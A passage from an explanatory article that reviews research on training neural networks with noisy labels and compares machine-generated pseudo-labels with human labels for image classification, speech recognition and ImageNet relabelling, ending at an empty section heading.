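In the first row, two thirds of the given labels were wrong, and the network still labelled most of its training images correctly. This is possible because the right label only has to be the most common one. With ten classes, the wrong labels were spread over nine alternatives, which received 7.5% each on average, against 32.6% for the right label. Most of the improvement came from the first round of training, and retraining added a few points. With clean labels, the same network reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on CIFAR-100, so neither round fully made up for the noise.

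Keeping only agreed labels worked best in every row, even though it discarded 69% of the images in the first row and 89% in the fourth. Two wrong labels rarely match by chance when there are many classes, so a match is good evidence that both are right. On CIFAR-10 with strong noise, 76% of the agreed labels were correct. If errors in the two kinds of label had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 86% would have been correct. The two kinds evidently share some mistakes, as expected when one comes from a model trained on the other.

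The usual alternative in self-training is to keep the labels the model is most confident about. With strong noise, retraining on the half it was most confident about gave 62.1% on CIFAR-10 and 25.0% on CIFAR-100. Both results were worse than with agreement filtering, and the CIFAR-100 result was barely better than with full retraining. Agreement filtering also did well on news articles in four categories. When only 35.5% of the given labels were correct, test accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.6% with full retraining and to 81.0% with agreed labels. But the network in that test was a version of BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of other text, so the given labels weren't its only source of knowledge.

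In the last row of the table, the predicted labels were slightly less accurate than the given ones, yet the network trained on them did slightly better, at 57.0% against 55.8%. Das and colleagues argue in their theory that we can expect retraining to help only if the predicted labels are more accurate than the given ones, so something other than label accuracy must have made a difference here.

Consistency may explain the gain. The first network's mistakes depend on what is in the image, so a second network of the same design can reproduce them by learning the same rule, whereas random mistakes follow no rule. But the difference is small, and the experiment didn't measure consistency. The retrained network also had an extra stage of training from a fresh start, which may account for some of the gain.

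The result also doesn't show that consistent errors are harmless in general. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, human errors, which cluster on similar pictures, did more damage than artificial errors at the same rate. The two findings may be compatible because a student model loses little by copying mistakes that a similar network would have made anyway, whereas human mistakes can teach it new ones. Testing this guess would require sets of labels that are equally accurate but have errors from different sources.

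### Why networks learn the pattern before the mistakes

The model in the crow example was too simple to tell the photographs apart, but a large network can memorise every label, including the wrong ones. Once it has, its labels for the training examples just copy the given ones, and retraining on them achieves nothing. The method works only because networks usually memorise wrong labels late in training. *ChronoSelect* (2025) credits a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues with showing that networks first learn simple patterns from the clean examples and only later fit the wrong labels.

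*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures how often multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, correct wrong labels in their training data. After five passes through the data, the networks gave the true label for 96% of the mislabelled training examples when 20% of labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. The networks began memorising the wrong labels after 10 to 12 passes, and reproduced at least 96% of them by the end of training.

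Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones because each update to the parameters combines changes computed from many examples. Correctly labelled images of crows produce similar changes, which add up, while randomly mislabelled ones produce changes in various directions, which mostly cancel. The network therefore becomes good at recognising crows first, and this also shifts its answers for the mislabelled images towards "crow". Once it fits the correct labels, they produce little further change. The wrong labels then dominate the updates, and the network fits them using details of the individual images. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives these two stages mathematically for a small image network and also finds them in experiments.

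The same thing happens in language models. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), researchers trained models on additions of four-digit numbers, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. After 4,000 training steps, one model gave the correct answer to nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had only been shown wrong answers to them. After about 5,000 steps it began giving the wrong answers. By the end it reproduced them but still solved new sums almost perfectly, so memorisation doesn't always damage what a network has learned. However, the network could no longer have been used to correct the labels for the mislabelled sums.

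*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks can reverse the usual order and fit the wrong labels before the correct ones when every update uses the whole dataset, instead of the usual small random batch. This happened in an arithmetic task and with handwritten digits. The proposed explanation is that each mislabelled example can produce a larger change in the network than a clean one.

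When to stop training therefore matters a lot. Das and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-100 with medium noise, once for 40 passes with the help of correctly labelled validation images and once for 100 passes without them. Before retraining, test accuracy was 37.5% with the validation images and 26.0% without. Retraining on agreed labels raised these to 43.9% and 30.5%, so retraining didn't undo the damage from training too long.

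### Correcting labels during training

A network can also use its predictions while it is still learning, without a separate round of relabelling. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, replaced each training label with a mixture of the given label and the network's current prediction. The loss for one example is

$$L=-\sum_k\big[\beta t_k+(1-\beta)z_k\big]\log q_k.$$

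Here $q_k$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$, $t_k$ is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class, and $z_k$ is 1 for the class with the highest $q_k$ and 0 for the rest. This is the hard version; a soft version replaces $z_k$ with $q_k$ inside the brackets. $\beta$ sets the weight of the given label, and the best value for the hard version on handwritten digits was 0.8. With that value, if someone labelled an image "3" and the network predicts "8", the new target is 80% "3" and 20% "8". The network is then penalised less for disagreeing with the given label.

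The method relies on the network learning the common pattern before its predictions are used to adjust the labels, so Reed and colleagues began with a network already trained in the ordinary way on the given labels. They argue that as the network's predictions improve, it gets better at identifying labels that conflict with those of similar images. They also warn that if the given labels get too little weight, the network can learn from its own errors.

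In the digit experiment, some labels were replaced with wrong ones, always the same wrong label for a given digit. Hard bootstrapping made the network much more accurate, while soft bootstrapping helped only slightly. On recognising emotions in faces, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.8% with the hard version and to 85.6% with the soft one.

The largest improvement came in finding people in photographs, where the main problem with the labels was that many boxes were missing. Ordinary training penalizes the network for detecting a person whom nobody marked. Hard bootstrapping reduced that penalty, and average precision, a score that combines precision at different levels of recall, rose from 30.9% to 44.6%. An older method, which ignores the network's four most confident detections, reached 44.1%. On a task with 200 kinds of object, the gain was only about half a point.

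*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that learn mathematics. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training rewards those whose final answer matches the label. Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate on mislabelled problems as well as on correctly labelled ones. The researchers therefore replaced a label with the most common answer once that answer was becoming more frequent and had stayed the same over time. When half the labels were strings that the model would almost never produce, their method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%. Across the noise levels they tried, from 10% to 90%, the average gain was 3.6 points with these labels and 3.9 points when the wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers.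 Their theory assumes that the model favours the right answer over the wrong label from the start, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the model already tends to make.

### How much weight should each label get?

Full retraining doesn't use the given labels, agreement filtering discards every example whose given and predicted labels conflict, and bootstrapping mixes the two labels in fixed proportions. In *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) ask how best to combine the two over several rounds of retraining. They again assume two classes and labels flipped at random with probability $p$, and they add correction terms to offset the effect of reusing the same data each round.

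Let $s$ be the model's score for an example, positive if it favours the class $+1$, and let $\hat y$ be the given label. If $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the two classes, the odds that the true label is $+1$ are

$$\frac{P(y=+1\mid s,\hat y)}{P(y=-1\mid s,\hat y)}=\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}\times\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\hat y}\times e^{c_t s}.$$

The middle factor is the evidence from the given label, and the last is the evidence from the model. The number $c_t$ depends on the separation of the classes, the amount of data and the model's quality in round $t$. If these odds imply a probability $q$ that the true label is $+1$, the best target for the next round is $2q-1$, the expected value of the true label. This target is close to $+1$ or $-1$ when the evidence is clear and close to 0 when it is balanced, so doubtful examples have little influence on the next model.

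For example, suppose the classes are equally common, the given label is $-1$, and the model's score alone implies odds of 9 to 1 for $+1$. If 20% of given labels are wrong, the given label lowers the odds to 2.25 to 1, and the target is 0.38. If 45% are wrong, it lowers the odds only to about 7.4 to 1, and the target is 0.76. Full retraining would use a target of 1 in both cases, while agreement filtering would drop the example.

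Javanmard and colleagues tested a practical version on photographs of two noodle soups, pho and ramen. They trained only the final layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy after ten rounds.

| Wrong labels | First model | Full retraining | Agreed labels only | Weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 58.1% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| 40% | 67.5% | 74.6% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
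| 35% | 73.2% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 79.5% | 83.1% | 87.3% | 85.4% |

Weighting was much better at the highest noise level, but agreement filtering was slightly better when 35% or fewer of the labels were wrong. The weighting formula is optimal for data that follow the assumed distribution, but real photographs may not follow it. Weighting also needed more than one round to show its advantage. With 45% of the labels wrong, its accuracy after one round was 60.5%, lower than both alternatives. These figures are averages of three runs on a small test set, and accuracy varied by several points between runs in the noisiest settings. Weighting also requires a value for $p$, which the researchers knew because they had flipped the labels themselves. Someone with real crowd labels would have to estimate it.

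In the theory, another round of retraining improves a poor model but can make an already good one worse, even with the best weighting.

### Crowd errors are only partly random

The proofs by Das and colleagues and by Javanmard and colleagues apply to linear classifiers with two classes, and both assume that every example is equally likely to have a wrong label. Crowd errors don't fit this assumption because they are clustered. Both teams leave other kinds of errors for future work.

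*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a method that estimates, from a trained network, how many of its training labels are wrong. For CIFAR-10 with 20.3% random errors, the estimate from one network was 21.8% after two passes through the data and 19.4% after forty. With labels from single crowd workers, of which 16.5% were wrong, the estimate fell from 17.4% to 11.8%. This suggests that the network had learned more than a quarter of the human errors as if they were correct, but very few of the random ones. With the human labels, the estimate from a second network fell even more.

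If the network has learned a wrong label, its prediction will match that label, so the error will also pass an agreement filter. Methods that give the prediction more weight when the given label looks doubtful have a related weakness. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) points out that doubt about the given label isn't evidence that the prediction is right, since wrong labels may have distorted the features the prediction depends on.

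Retraining can still help when the label errors are human. Das and colleagues tested it on Wei and colleagues' crowd labels for CIFAR-100, about 40% of which are wrong. Test accuracy rose from 55.5% to 56.9% when they retrained on all of the model's predicted labels, and to 57.7% when they used only the predictions that matched the crowd labels. The second method's gain of 2.2 points was smaller than its gains with artificial noise on the same images, which were 3.7 points when 32% of labels were wrong and 6.8 points when 54% were. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed somewhat, but we would expect a smaller gain if the network had learned some of the workers' mistakes.

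## Do machine transcripts beat human transcripts for training speech models?

Machine transcripts have trained better speech recognisers than human transcripts in some experiments, most famously at Google in 2022. Later experiments compared both kinds of transcript on the same recordings, and some favoured machine transcripts while others favoured human ones. The result seems to depend largely on how accurate the model producing the machine transcripts is on the kind of speech being transcribed.

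### Google's 2022 experiment

Hwang and colleagues built recognisers for voice search, which is mostly short spoken commands, and for what they call medium-form speech, which is mostly conversation. Their 575,000 hours of labelled English speech consisted of about 27,000 hours of voice search, 26,000 of medium-form speech, 80,000 of dialects and 440,000 from YouTube. Another 1.15 million hours of voice search and medium-form speech had no labels.

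They trained the 600-million-parameter teacher as follows:

1. They trained a network on two tasks at once. One was to transcribe the labelled speech, and the other was to fill in hidden stretches of audio, which needs no labels. The tasks shared most of the network, but each had its own last three layers. The word error rate on voice search was 4.3%, compared with 4.5% for a network of the same size trained only on the labels.
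2. This network transcribed the 575,000 hours itself, and they trained it further on its own transcripts. Its error rate fell to 4.1%.
3. The improved network transcribed the same speech again. They went back to the network from step 1 and trained it on the new transcripts, with 1,000 hours of human labels mixed in. The error rate was now 4.0%.
4. They tried another round, which left the error rate at 4.0%.

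In each round, a separate module estimated how likely each transcript was to be right, and the researchers dropped the recordings with low scores.

The student model has 155 million parameters. Its first seven layers use only past sound, and another ten also use the next 0.9 seconds. After training on the original labels, the model had an error rate of 5.9% on voice search and 3.2% on medium-form speech. After training on transcripts from the teacher in step 2, its error rates were 5.1% and 2.6%, a 13.6% relative reduction on voice search.

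Hwang and colleagues also ran a side-by-side test with users. The student trained on pseudo-labels won 30 comparisons and lost 8, a split that would occur less than one time in a thousand if the two were equally good. This result doesn't depend on the transcripts in the test set, so it suggests the improvement isn't just an effect of how they scored the models.

They then tested whether some human labels would still help. They trained the large network from step 1 on transcripts from the step 2 teacher, replacing different amounts of those transcripts with human labels.

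| Human labels in the mix | Error rate, voice search | Error rate, medium-form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 330 hours | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 hours | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 4,000 hours | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| All | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The 1,000-hour mix did best, but only by 0.1 points, and Hwang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the best amount is uncertain. Even 4,000 hours is less than 1% of the data, and so few human labels are unlikely to do real harm. The difference between using no human labels and using only human labels is larger and appears on both kinds of speech. For the small student, adding 1,000 hours of human labels made no difference. Hwang and colleagues still recommend keeping a few human labels, warning that label quality deteriorates over many generations without them.

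### How much of the gain comes from better labels?

The teacher was larger and had trained on more speech, so some of the student's improvement must come from learning from a stronger model. That part of the improvement isn't evidence that the human labels were bad.

The mixing test largely avoids this problem. Its models were the same size as their teacher and were trained on the same audio, and they all started from a network that had already used the unlabelled speech. Pseudo-labels still gave an error rate of 4.1% on voice search, against 4.3% for human labels. That is a relative reduction of about 5%, roughly a third the size of the headline result. We would expect this kind of gain if the teacher had averaged out some of the random mistakes in its training labels.

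Even this comparison has two weaknesses. Hwang and colleagues report that the row with only human labels has the same error rates as the starting network, and it isn't clear whether they trained that network any further. If they didn't, the pseudo-label models also benefited from extra training. The confidence filter also removed an unreported number of recordings from the pseudo-labelled data, perhaps including the hardest ones.

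A more serious problem is that about 77% of the baseline's "human" labels were not ordinary human transcripts. The paper's list of datasets marks the labels for the 440,000 hours from YouTube as "semi", not "human". They came from YouTube's video transcriptions, after a filter had removed the less certain ones. The experiment shows that the teacher's labels were better than this mixture, but they might not have been better than the 133,000 hours of human transcripts alone. The researchers could have tested this by training one student on human transcripts of the voice search recordings and another on the teacher's transcripts of the same recordings, but they don't report such a test.

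The pseudo-label student also had a head start. Hwang and colleagues describe training it "on top of" the other student, which had already learned from the original labels, although they also say that the two differed only in their labels. To test whether the starting point mattered for the large model, they started from three networks, one trained only on YouTube (5.3% error on voice search), one trained on all the labels (4.5%) and the one from step 1 (4.3%). All three reached 4.1% after training on the same teacher's transcripts. A head start therefore made no visible difference to the large model, but they didn't repeat this test with the small one.

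The size of the pseudo-label student's advantage also depends on the baseline. Hwang and colleagues gave the human-label student an extra stage of training that directly reduces the expected number of word errors, and its error rate on voice search fell from 5.9% to 5.5%. The pseudo-label student's 5.1% is a relative reduction of only about 7% from this stronger baseline. The same extra training made the pseudo-label student worse, raising its error rate to 5.5%. It kept its lead on medium-form speech, at 2.6% against 2.9%. The user test used the weaker baseline, so we don't know whether users would have preferred the pseudo-label student to the stronger baseline.

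Finally, the teacher had trained on the original labels for many of the recordings it later transcribed, so its transcripts of them may have been unusually good. The researchers checked this by training students on pseudo-labels for other audio:

- With 900,000 hours of voice search that had never had labels, the student's error rate was 5.4%.
- With 150,000 hours of more recent voice search, it was 5.5%.
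- With voice search recordings to which they had added noise and echo, it was also 5.5%.

All three results beat the 5.9% baseline, so the advantage doesn't depend on relabelling familiar recordings. But the advantage was only about half as large as before, roughly the same as that of the human-label student with extra training. The large model was much less sensitive to the change of audio, with error rates between 4.1% and 4.2%.

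The evidence that machine transcripts are better labels is fairly good, but the effect is probably smaller than 13.6%, and the labels they were compared with were also partly automatic.

### Are human transcripts inconsistent?

Hwang and colleagues attribute their result partly to consistency, which they didn't measure. Other evidence suggests that human transcripts are inconsistent, and one likely cause is style. If someone says "I, uh, I like it", one transcriber might write every sound and another might write "I like it". Both are reasonable, but a model trained on both has to predict which style to use.

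*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compares four human transcripts of the same 10 hours of African American English. The word error rate between one human version and another ranged from about 10% to about 20%. Some of these differences are mistakes, but many come from style or from how the transcriber handled the dialect's grammar.

Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, measured the effect of style alone by comparing full transcripts with versions that left out only the hesitations, repetitions and false starts. The two versions differed by 3.7% of words for TED talks and by 12.1% for recorded meetings. Both differences are large compared with the gap of less than one point between Google's two students.

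They also trained copies of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on such mixtures, varying the share of full transcripts from none to all. When the share was between 15% and 85%, the model sometimes wrote hesitations down and sometimes left them out, and users could not control which. The original Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts in many styles, has the same problem. Its candidate transcripts for the same audio typically differed by up to 15% of characters on meeting recordings with hesitations, but hardly at all on clean audiobooks.

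This supports part of the consistency argument, but it also suggests a way to keep the human labels. Wagner and colleagues marked each training example with the style of its transcript. With the markers, the model's F1 score for hesitations and similar events stayed around 80% for every mixture. Without them, the score was 2% at 10% full transcripts. If mixed style is the main problem with a set of human transcripts, marking the style may work as well as replacing them.

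Researchers had already used machine transcripts to get a uniform style. For *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) combined about 21,000 hours of speech from nine public datasets and had Whisper transcribe all of it, partly to give the datasets the same formatting. They then trained a student model with half as many parameters as Whisper. Its average error rate on short recordings from unfamiliar sources was 10.1%, against Whisper's 9.1%, and it was nearly six times as fast. They didn't train the same student on the original human transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether uniform formatting improved the student.

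Their method also relied heavily on those human transcripts. They compared each machine transcript with the human one, after removing differences in formatting, and discarded the recording if the two differed by more than 10%. This removed 45% of the data but reduced the student's average error rate from 13.4% to 11.4% in a short training run. The filter works much like the one Das and colleagues used on noisy image labels, which also checked for agreement. Gandhi and colleagues note that a strict threshold keeps only the easiest recordings.

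Machine transcripts from unknown sources are less attractive as training data. *OLMoASR* (2025), which presents a set of open speech recognisers, tried to remove them from web data, citing earlier evidence that they make worse training material. Signs of a machine transcript included repeated lines and text entirely in capitals or lower case. A developer who finds such a transcript online can't tell how good the recogniser was, whereas Hwang and colleagues could choose and test their teacher.

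### The same recordings with both kinds of transcript

Matched comparisons, in which only the source of the labels differs, avoid several of the problems with the Google experiment. The best result for machine transcripts comes from Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*. They ran three recognisers on every recording and marked where the outputs disagreed. A language model that can process audio then used the recording to produce a corrected transcript. They trained the same small recogniser separately on these transcripts, on a simpler vote among the three recognisers, and on the human transcripts, using either 960 hours of audiobooks or 1,410 hours of calls.

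| Test speech | Human text | Vote of three recognisers | Corrected machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 3.40% | 3.38% | 3.22% |
| Audiobooks, difficult | 8.32% | 8.44% | 8.34% |
| Banking calls | 9.0% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| Insurance calls | 8.2% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Retail calls | 11.2% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Telecoms calls | 8.8% | 9.9% | 8.6% |

Training on the corrected transcripts worked slightly better than training on the human transcripts in five of the six tests, even though the two differed by 9.3% of words on the training calls. Either many of those differences were errors in the human transcripts, or they didn't harm the student model's training. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the machine transcripts may be better than the human ones, but they didn't check the disagreements against a more careful transcript.

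Their language model had also learned from 289 additional hours of calls with human transcripts. To test whether this explained the gain, they added those hours to the baseline recognisers' training data, which lowered error rates by 0.1 to 0.2 points. They conclude that the extra data wasn't the main source of the improvement. That is convincing for the improvement over the simple vote, which was more than a point, but the lead over human transcripts on calls was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Allowing for the extra data, machine and human transcripts look about equal there.

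Human labels have a small advantage in lip reading, where a model transcribes speech from silent video. Udrea, Diaconu and Alexe (2026) collected 200 hours of Romanian podcasts for *VSRo-200*. A version of Whisper tuned for Romanian transcribed the soundtracks, and people also transcribed 100 of the hours, following a single set of rules. The lip-reading model trained on these transcripts received only video of the speakers' faces.

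With 100 hours of training data, the model's error rate for new speakers was 53.2% with human transcripts and 53.8% with machine transcripts. For speakers who also appeared in the training data, the rates were 48.3% and 49.7%. Each figure is an average of three runs, which differed by much less than the 1.4-point gap for familiar speakers and somewhat less than the 0.6-point gap for new ones. The advantage of human transcripts shrank as the training data grew. Using all 200 hours with machine transcripts cut the error rate for new speakers to 48.8%, so doubling the amount of video helped about eight times as much as switching to human transcripts. Someone with plenty of unlabelled video and little money would do better with machine transcripts here, even though human transcripts give slightly better results for the same amount of video.

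The human transcribers followed the same rules, which may have helped. Google's labels came from several datasets and partly from YouTube, so they probably varied more in style. Neither experiment tested this directly.

### When the teacher is weak

The advantage of correct text is much larger when the model producing the transcripts makes many mistakes. In *Pseudo2Real*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper's "small" version on English spoken with ten African accents, using either its own transcripts or the correct text. The average error rate fell from 54.9% to 47.2% with its own transcripts and to 41.0% with the correct text. For the smaller "tiny" version, the rate was 89.3% with its own transcripts and 62.6% with the correct text.

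A better teacher closed most of this gap. On five of the accents, the small model averaged 46.0% after training on its own transcripts, 42.7% after training on a medium-sized Whisper's transcripts, and 41.9% after training on the correct text. The largest Whisper was a worse teacher than the medium one, at 45.0%, so a model's size alone isn't a reliable guide to the quality of its labels.

Lin and colleagues also give an example of how a teacher model's systematic error spreads to a student. In one training recording, the teacher transcribed "survived" as "as a vif". After training on such transcripts, the student transcribed "survives" as "is a vice" in a different sentence, although it had recognised that word correctly before training.

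Label errors did even more damage in a study of speech synthesis, where the model must learn exactly which sounds go with which words so that it can read text aloud. In *From Reliable Text to Real Voices*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a Burmese system first on artificial speech, then on 11.6 hours of real recordings labelled with either the official text or transcripts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored each system by transcribing its speech with a speech recogniser and counting the characters that differed from the text it was supposed to read.

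The error rate was 17.4% before the real recordings were added. Adding them with the official text lowered it to 15.5%, but adding them with machine transcripts raised it to 23.7%, so the badly labelled speech was worse for pronunciation than no real speech. Halving the weight of the machine-labelled examples brought the error rate down only slightly, to 21.2%. The machine transcripts did help the system imitate a speaker's voice, slightly more than the official text did, probably because imitation depends more on the recording than on getting every word right.

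The official text in this study came from FLEURS, a collection of recordings in which, according to Gandhi and colleagues, speakers read prepared sentences aloud. Because the text was written before the recording rather than transcribed from it, it should contain fewer mistakes than a crowd worker's transcript would. The experiment shows how much machine errors can hurt, but it doesn't show that ordinary human transcripts would have outperformed machine transcripts by the same margin.

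Lu and colleagues were able to repair much of the damage without human labels. For 92 hours of Burmese broadcasts, they compared the transcripts from two different recognisers. If $d$ is the share of characters on which the two disagreed, capped at 1, each recording received the weight

$$w=\max\{0.1,\ (1-d)^3\}.$$

Recordings on which the recognisers agreed completely got full weight, while those with 50% disagreement got about an eighth of that. This weighting lowered the error rate from 23.3% to 16.9%. When the researchers shuffled the same weights randomly among the recordings, the error rate was 21.3%, so most of the improvement came from identifying the unreliable transcripts. Agreement was a useful but far from perfect sign of accuracy. The machine transcripts of the FLEURS recordings had an average character error rate of 5.9% where the recognisers nearly agreed and 32.3% where they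 disagreed most.

Police radio is harder still. In *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two general recognisers initially got between 34% and 44% of words wrong on recordings from Baltimore and Chicago. Training on their own unfiltered transcripts reduced the error rate of the better recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, from 34.4% to 31.5% in Chicago but left it almost unchanged in Baltimore, at about 36%. The other recogniser, Whisper, got worse in Baltimore.

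The recognisers' confidence scores were little help in finding bad transcripts. Using a language model to check whether each transcript sounded like plausible police radio worked better, and lowered Qwen3-ASR's word error rate in Chicago to 30.5%. When the researchers instead used human transcripts to keep only the machine transcripts with a word error rate of at most 20%, Qwen3-ASR's error rate fell to 27.0%, even though only 9 of the 24 hours remained. Training on a smaller set of accurate labels therefore worked better than training on a larger set with more errors. The researchers didn't train a recogniser on human transcripts from the same city, so we can't tell whether human or machine transcripts would have produced the better recogniser.

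### Information that the machine leaves out

A machine transcript can have the right words and still leave out what the model is supposed to learn. Phonetic transcription, for example, records the sounds a person actually made. *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* (2026) compared human phonetic labels with labels from software that converts written words into their expected sounds. Because the software works only from the text, its labels don't show when a speaker dropped a consonant. Training first on 5,300 hours of speech with these machine labels helped when there were fewer than about 20 to 30 hours of human labels. Above that amount, it didn't help significantly and often made the results worse.

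Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Xing-Audio-NVVASR*, found a similar problem in a recogniser that marks laughter, coughs and breaths as well as words. Their teacher model was usually right when it marked a breath, but it found only 9% and 11% of the breaths that people had marked in two sets of recordings from audio and podcast platforms. Checking whether two models agree won't reveal a breath that both miss, so the researchers used separate breath detectors to choose recordings for people to correct.

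Adding 24,000 human-labelled recordings to the training data, which came to about 800,000 recordings in total, raised the student model's F1 score for breaths from 36.5% to 57.3% with everything else fixed. These scores are from a corrected test set with 510 labelled breaths. The original human labels for the test set included only 172, and when the same two models were scored against those, the added training labels appeared to lower the score from 57.2% to 47.9%.

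## Do machine labels beat human labels for images?

Whether machine labels beat human labels for images depends mainly on how much each label has to describe. Machine labels have trained better classifiers than ImageNet's original labels, which name one object per picture. When the task is to outline every object of some kind, machine labels have matched human-checked ones in one test, but only after a second set of models checked the machine labels. When every object in a street scene needs a box around it, human labels have trained much better models than machine labels.

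### Re-labelling ImageNet

To build ImageNet, researchers searched the internet for pictures of a class, such as "school bus", and asked people whether each picture showed it. People judged each label on its own, so a plausible label could pass even if another class fitted better. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". They also found many pictures with several prominent objects but only one label, and pairs of classes that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

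They re-labelled the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to test classifiers:

1. They collected candidate labels from six classifiers and added the original label. On 256 images that five experts had labelled, the candidates included 97.1% of the experts' labels.
2. If all the classifiers agreed with the original label, they kept it. This left 24,889 images.
3. They showed each of these images to five crowd workers with up to eight candidates side by side. For each candidate, the workers answered yes, no or maybe.
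4. They combined the answers with Dawid and Skene's method. For animals, which non-experts often confuse, they counted the original label as a sixth vote.

This relabeling gave 46,837 images at least one label, and the rest were dropped. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's new labels.

By this standard, the original human labels were right 90.02% of the time. Two classifiers did slightly better, with BiT-L scoring 90.54% and a Noisy Student network 90.55%. A combination of three models reached 91.20%. The single classifiers led by only about 250 images, but the original human labels were no longer the best available guess at what people would say after looking more carefully.

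Six classifiers proposed the candidate labels, which might have biased the comparison towards the classifiers' answers. BiT-L was one of the six, so workers always had the chance to approve its first choice. Noisy Student wasn't one of them and scored just as well, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result.

The extra training data matters more. The best classifier trained on ImageNet alone scored 88.65%, which is below the original labels' score. BiT-L was also trained on a much larger set of labelled pictures. Noisy Student is more surprising because its extra pictures had no human labels. Xie, Luong and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2020, trained a teacher on ImageNet, used it to label 300 million other pictures, and trained a larger student on both sets. The only human labels used were therefore ImageNet's own, yet the student's predictions were slightly more accurate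 than those labels.

Noisy Student raised accuracy on the original validation labels to 88.4%. In 2021 a related method, Meta Pseudo Labels, reached 90.2% by also adjusting the teacher according to how well its student did on human-labelled pictures. Both methods add pseudo-labelled pictures to the human-labelled ones without changing the human labels. Their results show that more data helps, but not whether pseudo-labels would be better than human labels for the same pictures.

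Strong classifiers also learn the habits of the people who labelled their training data. Most ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. According to Beyer and colleagues, picking one of the correct labels at random would match the original label on 29.9% of these pictures. Noisy Student matched it on 71.1%. It had learned which of several correct labels the dataset tends to use, which raises its score on the original labels without making it better at recognising objects.

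Beyer and colleagues also tested whether a classifier's predictions could improve training. They trained BiT-L on nine tenths of the training set, compared its predictions on the remaining tenth with the given labels, and repeated this for every tenth. They deleted the roughly 10% of pictures where the prediction and the given label differed, and relabeled none. After 270 passes through the data, a standard network, ResNet-50, scored 77.8% on the original validation labels, compared with 76.9% without the deletions. On the new labels, it scored 83.7%, compared with 82.9%.

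### When a correct label is wrong for part of the picture

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) went further in *Re-labeling ImageNet* and used a method called ReLabel to replace the labels of all 1.28 million training pictures. Their main concern was random cropping, a standard training technique. Each time a picture comes up in training, the software cuts out a random part, covering between 8% and 100% of the picture's area, and enlarges it to the usual size. The variety helps the network generalise, but the label doesn't change with the crop. If a picture labelled "ox" also shows a barn, some crops will contain only the barn, and the network will learn to label it an ox.

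About 8% of crops miss the labelled object completely. More careful labelling wouldn't fix this, because "ox" is a correct label for the whole picture. The network needs labels for each part of the picture. People could provide them, but very slowly. Yun and colleagues mention an earlier project in which five experts took more than three months to list the classes in 2,000 pictures, without marking where anything was.

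They labelled the images with a Noisy Student network instead. Such a classifier normally averages its evidence over the whole picture before it scores the classes. They left out the averaging step to get a separate set of scores for each cell of a 15-by-15 grid, and saved this grid once for each picture. In training, they averaged the scores over the cells inside each crop and turned the result into probabilities. A crop with an ox in front of a barn might get a soft label of 60% "ox" and 40% "barn", while a crop of the barn alone would get mostly "barn".

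A model trained on one label per picture can recognise several objects. Suppose the training set has many pictures of an ox beside a barn, half labelled "ox" and half "barn". If the network can't predict which label a picture has, it minimises its loss by giving each class a probability of 50%. The inconsistency of the human labels therefore provides useful information about what the pictures contain.

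Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with several versions of the machine labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Original human labels | 77.5% |
| Machine labels, one class per picture | 77.5% |
| Machine labels, one class per crop | 78.4% |
| Machine labels, several classes per picture | 78.5% |
| Machine labels, several classes per crop | 78.9% |

The second row is the closest to a matched comparison, because its machine labels have the same form as the human ones, and they gave no improvement. So the 1.4-point gain came from labeling several objects and their locations, which the human labels could not record. Accuracy on Beyer and colleagues' new labels rose by the same amount, from 83.6% to 85.0%, so the student was not just getting better at reproducing the quirks of ImageNet's original labels.

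The gain is probably much the same as that from distillation. When Yun and colleagues ran a large teacher on every crop during training, the student reached 79.0%, but this took 78 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with 13.6 days for ReLabel. The quality of the labelling model also matters. With labels from a much smaller network, ResNet-50 scored 76.1%, worse than with the human labels, even though the machine labels still described each crop separately.

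### Outlining objects

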